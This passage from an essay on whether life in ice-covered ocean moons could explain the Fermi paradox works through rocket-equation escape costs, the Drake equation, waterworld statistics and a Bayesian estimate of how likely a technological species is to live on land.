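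Natural cracks probably wouldn't provide an easier way through Europa's ice. According to JPL, the cracks and pores Juno detected there are only centimetres across and extend to depths of a few hundred feet. On Enceladus, the plumes show that some cracks do reach the ocean. On Ganymede, the pressure beneath 150 km of ice would be nearly 200 MPa, almost twice that in Earth's deepest trench. Clements's doubt that beings sealed under ice could conceive of a universe outside is most plausible for shells this thick.

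### Rockets from a small moon

Once on the surface, the inhabitants of a small moon would find it much easier than we do to reach space. Europa's escape speed, the speed at which an object can coast away without falling back, is about 2.0 km/s. Earth's is 11.2 km/s. The rocket equation shows how much this matters:

m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / vₑ)

The left side is the mass ratio, the rocket's mass with fuel divided by its mass without it. Δv is the speed the rocket has to gain, and vₑ is the speed of its exhaust. With an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, typical of a chemical rocket, the ideal mass ratio is about 2 for leaving Europa and 42 for leaving Earth. Fuel would make up about half of the rocket's launch mass on Europa and nearly 98 percent on Earth.

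A craft that has only just escaped Europa is still in orbit around Jupiter. Leaving the solar system from Europa's surface in one burn, without help from the gravity of other planets, would take about 6.7 km/s and a mass ratio of about 9.5, compared with about 16.7 km/s and a mass ratio of about 260 from Earth. Europa's advantage would hardly matter to a civilization with engines that could settle the galaxy in 100 million years, because that would require average speeds of hundreds of kilometres per second.

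Low gravity also makes up for much of the weight of water. Filling a ten-cubic-metre cabin takes about 12 kg of air for a human crew, but 10 tonnes of water for a crew that lives in it. Launching those 10 tonnes from Europa takes a 20-tonne rocket in the ideal case, about the same size as the rocket needed to launch half a tonne from Earth. Stern's point about carrying "copious water supplies" is weaker still for life on the surface, because settlers could melt the ice that Europa's surface is made of. Uncrewed probes would need no water, and human exploration of the outer planets has so far relied entirely on them.

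The closest parallel to Stern's trapped civilizations is in *Introducing the Exoplanet Escape Factor and the Fishbowl Worlds* (Quiroga Rodríguez, 2023), which concludes that physical limits alone might keep some species at home until they die out. A world's escape factor is its escape speed divided by Earth's. Quiroga Rodríguez puts the practical limit for spaceflight at about 2.2, or an escape speed of 24.6 km/s. A rocket with the same 3 km/s exhaust would need a mass ratio of about 3,700 to reach that speed.

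Fishbowl worlds also include those whose inhabitants are confined by a single ocean or an outer crust. Quiroga Rodríguez raises the difficulty of developing electronics under water. Europa could qualify on those grounds, but its escape factor is only 0.18. A civilization buried in a large, ice-covered planet might face a thick shell and strong gravity. In the small moons that provide most of the evidence for Stern's idea, a civilization would mainly struggle to invent the technology and get through the ice.

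## Whether buried oceans would explain the silence

Suppose civilizations do arise under ice, and the ice hides them and keeps them from leaving their worlds. Whether that would explain the silence depends on how many other civilizations live on the surfaces of their worlds.

### Few civilizations or hidden ones

The Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, makes it easier to compare answers to the Fermi paradox:

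N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of detectable civilizations. R* is the number of stars that form each year, fp is the share of stars with planets, and ne is the number of habitable worlds in each planetary system. fl is the share of those worlds where life starts, and fi is the share of worlds with life where intelligence develops. fc is the share of intelligent species that become detectable, and L is how long they stay detectable.

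Rare-Earth answers make ne, fl or fi very small, so that few civilizations ever exist. According to Cato Unbound's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (2014), supporters of this view include Hart as well as Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee, whose book *Rare Earth* gave it its name. Some argue that planets with stable surface water are rare, and others argue that life starts less readily on such planets than it did on Earth.

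Stern's proposal raises ne, because it counts icy moons as habitable, and lowers fc, because astronomers can't detect a civilization under ice. Civilizations are then common but hidden and confined, much as in the zoo hypothesis, in which aliens know about us and deliberately keep away. The physicist and novelist David Brin, in *Xenology*, objects that the zoo hypothesis requires every civilization in the galaxy to cooperate. Stars circle the galaxy at different speeds, so our neighbours change, and within ten million years the Sun could drift into the territory of a species that ignored the rule. Stern's idea has an advantage here, because ice hides civilizations without any agreement between them.

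If technology never arises under ice, for lack of fire or for some other reason, the proposal becomes an argument that technological species are rare. The galaxy might still be full of intelligent animals, but few species would build anything astronomers could detect. The ice shell would then play no part in explaining the missing signals.

### Oceans without ice

Brin proposed his own ocean-based answer in 1983. The passage, quoted in Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" XII*, suggests that Earth may be one of the drier habitable planets. On planets with little or no land, tool-using species would have little chance to evolve, and most intelligent species might have "the outlook of whales, and never conceive of radio". In the science-fiction magazine Lightspeed, Brin later called this his favourite answer because it could greatly reduce the number of spacefaring species without being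 too pessimistic.

Simpson (2016), in *Bayesian evidence for the prevalence of waterworlds*, used statistics to reach a similar view of Earth. The amount of water on a planet need not match the size of its basins, so most planets should be nearly all land or nearly all sea. To compare the two, Simpson divides the volume of surface water by the volume needed to cover half the planet. Earth's ratio is about 4, and a planet with a ratio above about 10 has almost no land.

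Humans could only have evolved on a planet below that limit. If most habitable planets are above it, the few below it will tend to be close to it, as Earth is, whereas Earth's position would be a coincidence if most were far below it. Simpson finds that the evidence favours this selection effect over coincidence by a factor of about 6, which is fairly modest support and comes from a single planet. Natural processes might also keep land and sea in balance on most planets, though Simpson doubts they are strong enough.

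Centauri Dreams suggested that Simpson's argument might answer the Fermi paradox, but warned that it was highly speculative. Simpson did not present it as an answer, and also rejects the idea that an unusual Earth implies a nearly lifeless galaxy. Observers are most likely to find themselves on worlds that produce many observers, and such worlds can be unusual even if life is common.

The inhabitants of Brin's water worlds are not hidden by a shell, but they are silent because they have no land on which to develop technology. Stern's answer requires civilizations under the ice to develop technology without land. The better Brin's explanation works, the less likely those civilizations are to have radio.

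### Civilizations on open surfaces

The journalist George Dvorsky, writing in Gizmodo, made the main objection to Stern's proposal. He argued that the paradox depends on how many civilizations exist on worlds like Earth, and that hidden civilizations elsewhere do not reduce that number.

If the galaxy has 1,000,000 civilizations, and those in buried oceans outnumber those on open surfaces by 10,000 to 1, then about 100 live on open surfaces. They can see the stars, send signals and build spacecraft, and by Hart and Tipler's reasoning only one of them has to expand. There would still be 100 of them without the buried oceans. In the Drake equation, adding the oceans makes ne about 10,000 times larger and fc about 10,000 times smaller, so N doesn't change.

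A ratio of 10,000 to 1 is also generous to Stern. It requires about 100 buried oceans per star and one world with both land and sea per 100 stars. The stricter count of 0.8 buried oceans per star gives a ratio of 80 to 1, which would leave about 12,000 of the million civilizations on worlds with land.

Stern's proposal would help if there were an independent reason to fix the total number of civilizations. In *Xenology*, Brin starts with a million civilizations and supposes that at least one in a million lasts long enough to fill the galaxy. At that minimum rate, we should expect one such civilization. If all but 100 of the million were trapped under ice, the expected number would fall to 1 in 10,000, and an unsettled galaxy would not be surprising. But estimates of the total usually start from a count of habitable worlds, so including buried oceans raises the total without reducing the number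 of civilizations on the surface.

The proposal would also fit the silence if the dangers Stern lists, from impacts to stellar flares, left almost no surface world safe for long enough to produce a civilization. But those dangers would then explain the silence whether or not anyone lived under the ice.

If icy moons are habitable, the galaxy has many more places where civilizations could arise, which makes the silence harder to explain. An ice shell that traps and hides these additional civilizations removes the added difficulty but leaves the original paradox unchanged. This fits Stern's remark in *Where Are All the Intelligent Aliens?* that his idea is one element among several.

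The extra civilizations would go unnoticed only if the ice shell hid almost all of them. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, point out that the paradox would be almost as strong if 99 percent of civilizations destroyed themselves. Likewise, if 1 percent of the buried civilizations in the example managed to send a signal or leave, astronomers would have about 10,000 more to notice, a hundred times the number on open surfaces.

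### Whether the silence needs explaining

Sandberg and colleagues go further and argue that the silence needs no special explanation. In their view, the paradox comes from treating guesses about the Drake equation as known values. They illustrate this with a simple model that multiplies nine factors to get the chance of a civilization arising at each star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Setting all nine to the middle value, 0.1, gives a chance of one in a billion, or an average of 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. With those settings, the chance that the galaxy is empty is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

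If a computer instead picks each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21 percent of the time. The average is still 100 civilizations, but a few low factors can make the product tiny. When Sandberg and colleagues repeated the exercise with published estimates of the real factors, they found a 30 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy.

The 100 surface civilizations in the earlier example are also an average, so the silence is less surprising than that number makes it seem. Buried oceans would not change this conclusion much. Sandberg and colleagues think the uncertainty about how often life begins covers at least 200 powers of ten, and having 10,000 times as many habitable worlds makes up for only four of them.

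In Science's report on Stern's talk, *Why haven’t we had alien contact?* (2017), Douglas Vakoch, a psychologist who heads the organization Messaging Extraterrestrial Intelligence, also saw no need to invoke the paradox. He said that chemical signs of life are hard to detect from a distance and that finding them will probably take new telescopes and techniques. That is a good reason not to infer much from the lack of biosignatures, but it doesn't explain why nobody has come here, since we wouldn't have to detect visitors to the solar system across interstellar space.

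### Why humans live on land

If most civilizations live in oceans, it is odd that ours lives on land. Universe Today lists this conflict with the Copernican principle among the drawbacks of Stern's idea. Simpson had used the same reasoning to argue that land-dwelling observers probably far outnumber those in water. We have no reason to expect the two groups to be similar in size, so one is probably much larger, and we more likely belong to it.

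Lingam and colleagues quantify the objection, though they cite Clements's version of the idea rather than Stern's. They calculate the probability that a habitat chosen at random from those that have produced a technological intelligence is on land.

Their calculation starts with the ratio of suitable land habitats to suitable ocean habitats, which they call ξ (the Greek letter xi). Of the 0.1 rocky planets per star in habitable zones, they estimate that at most a tenth have both land and sea. That gives about 0.01 worlds with land per star, against about 100 with oceans, most of them buried:

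ξ ≈ 0.01 / 100 = 10⁻⁴

This assumes that the same share of each kind is actually suitable for a technological species. The other inputs are the rate λ at which such species arise and the time t for which a habitat stays suitable. If the rate is constant, the chance that at least one arises in that time is 1 − e^(−λt). With the same rate on land and in oceans, Bayes's theorem gives:

P(land | technological intelligence) = ξ(1 − e^(−λt_L)) / [ξ(1 − e^(−λt_L)) + (1 − e^(−λt_O))]

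Here t_L is the habitable span on land, 10 billion years, and t_O is the span in oceans, 1 billion years. Lingam and colleagues use a rate of 0.26 per billion years, which is close to one per 4 billion years, roughly the time it took on Earth. The chances of at least one technological species are then:

Land: 1 − e^(−0.26 × 10) ≈ 0.93

Ocean: 1 − e^(−0.26 × 1) ≈ 0.23

Putting these into the formula gives:

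P(land | technological intelligence) ≈ (10⁻⁴ × 0.93) / (10⁻⁴ × 0.93 + 0.23) ≈ 0.0004

That is about 1 in 2,500. It is so low because, if there were one world with land and 10,000 with oceans, the land world would have a 93 percent chance of producing a civilization, but the ocean worlds would produce about 2,300 between them.

The rate comes from a single planet, but the answer doesn't depend on it much. If technological species almost never arise, the tenfold longer span on land makes them ten times as likely to arise there, and the probability is about 1 in 1,000. If they are certain to arise everywhere, the longer span makes no difference and the probability is about 1 in 10,000.

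The number of oceans matters much more. With 0.8 buried oceans per star instead of 100, the same formula gives a probability of about 1 in 21, which would make us unusual but hardly astonishing. Stern's claim that buried oceans stay safe for a very long time makes the problem worse. If they stay habitable for as long as land does, the probability falls to 1 in 10,000 whatever the rate.

### Three ways out

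We may be a fluke. Lingam and colleagues also consider three ways in which a civilization on land could be typical. For each, they calculate how much worse oceans would have to be for land to produce at least half of all civilizations. The last column applies their formulas to a rate on land of 0.26 per billion years.

| What would make land normal | General requirement | Requirement at the Earth-based rate |
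|---|---|---|
| Technological species arise more slowly in oceans | Rate at least 1,000 times lower than on land | About 2,800 times lower |
| Oceans stay suitable for less time | Span at least 10,000 times shorter than on land | About 360,000 years |
| Fewer oceans are suitable at all | Suitable share 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than for land | About 2,500 times smaller |

A very short span is the least plausible of the three explanations. Even the 100 million years for which Enceladus might produce hydrogen is almost 300 times too long, and Lingam and colleagues themselves doubt this explanation. A much lower rate is easier to believe, because technology is difficult to develop without fire. Many oceans may also be unsuitable because they lack energy or nutrients, but those shortages seem unlikely to reduce the number of suitable oceans by a factor of several thousand.

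The three factors can also combine. If the rate, the span and the suitable share were each about 14 times lower in oceans than Lingam and colleagues first assumed, that would be enough, and none of those reductions seems far-fetched.

All three ways out weaken Stern's answer, because each makes humans typical by placing fewer civilizations in the oceans. If half of all civilizations arise on land, ice can hide at most the other half. To keep a large hidden majority, Stern has to accept that humans are unusual or show that the calculation compares us with the wrong group.

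### Who counts as an observer like us

The result depends on the reference class, the group we assume we are a random member of. Lingam and colleagues include any species with culture, language and advanced technology, and they accept that humans could be typical of one group and unusual in another. Humans may already be unusual in other ways, such as having a large moon and orbiting a Sun-like star when most stars are red dwarfs.

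Philosophers also disagree about what such an improbable position would prove. Suppose the galaxy either has civilizations only on land, or has the same number on land plus enough in buried oceans to make the total 2,500 times as large. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random observer from whichever galaxy is real. We would then be about 2,500 times more likely to find ourselves on land if the galaxy had no ocean civilizations. Someone who had been 99 percent sure that it had them should lower that probability to about 4 percent.

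Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is also evidence for a galaxy with more observers. The ocean-filled galaxy has about 2,500 times as many if civilizations are similar in size, so the two effects cancel out and living on land is no evidence against Stern. Simpson says his own method works under either assumption because it compares planets within one population. The figure of 1 in 2,500 is also the same under either assumption, but it counts against Stern only without the self-indication assumption.

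A simpler reply is that only surface dwellers may see the stars and ask where everybody is, in which case anyone who asks Fermi's question must live on a surface. Lingam and colleagues mention this possibility but say that its supporters would have to explain why most or all ocean civilizations never ask. Stern's proposal offers a possible explanation, since his ocean dwellers may not know that there is anything outside.

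A technological species under ice could wonder why it lived in water, or how many others like it there were, without ever having seen a star. Its inability to ask about the sky does not obviously exclude it from our reference class. The reply also works only if almost no buried civilizations know about the stars. If 1 percent of them learned about the stars and asked Fermi's question, only about 1 in 26 of the civilizations asking it would live on land. Those buried civilizations would also be the most likely to send a signal or try to leave.
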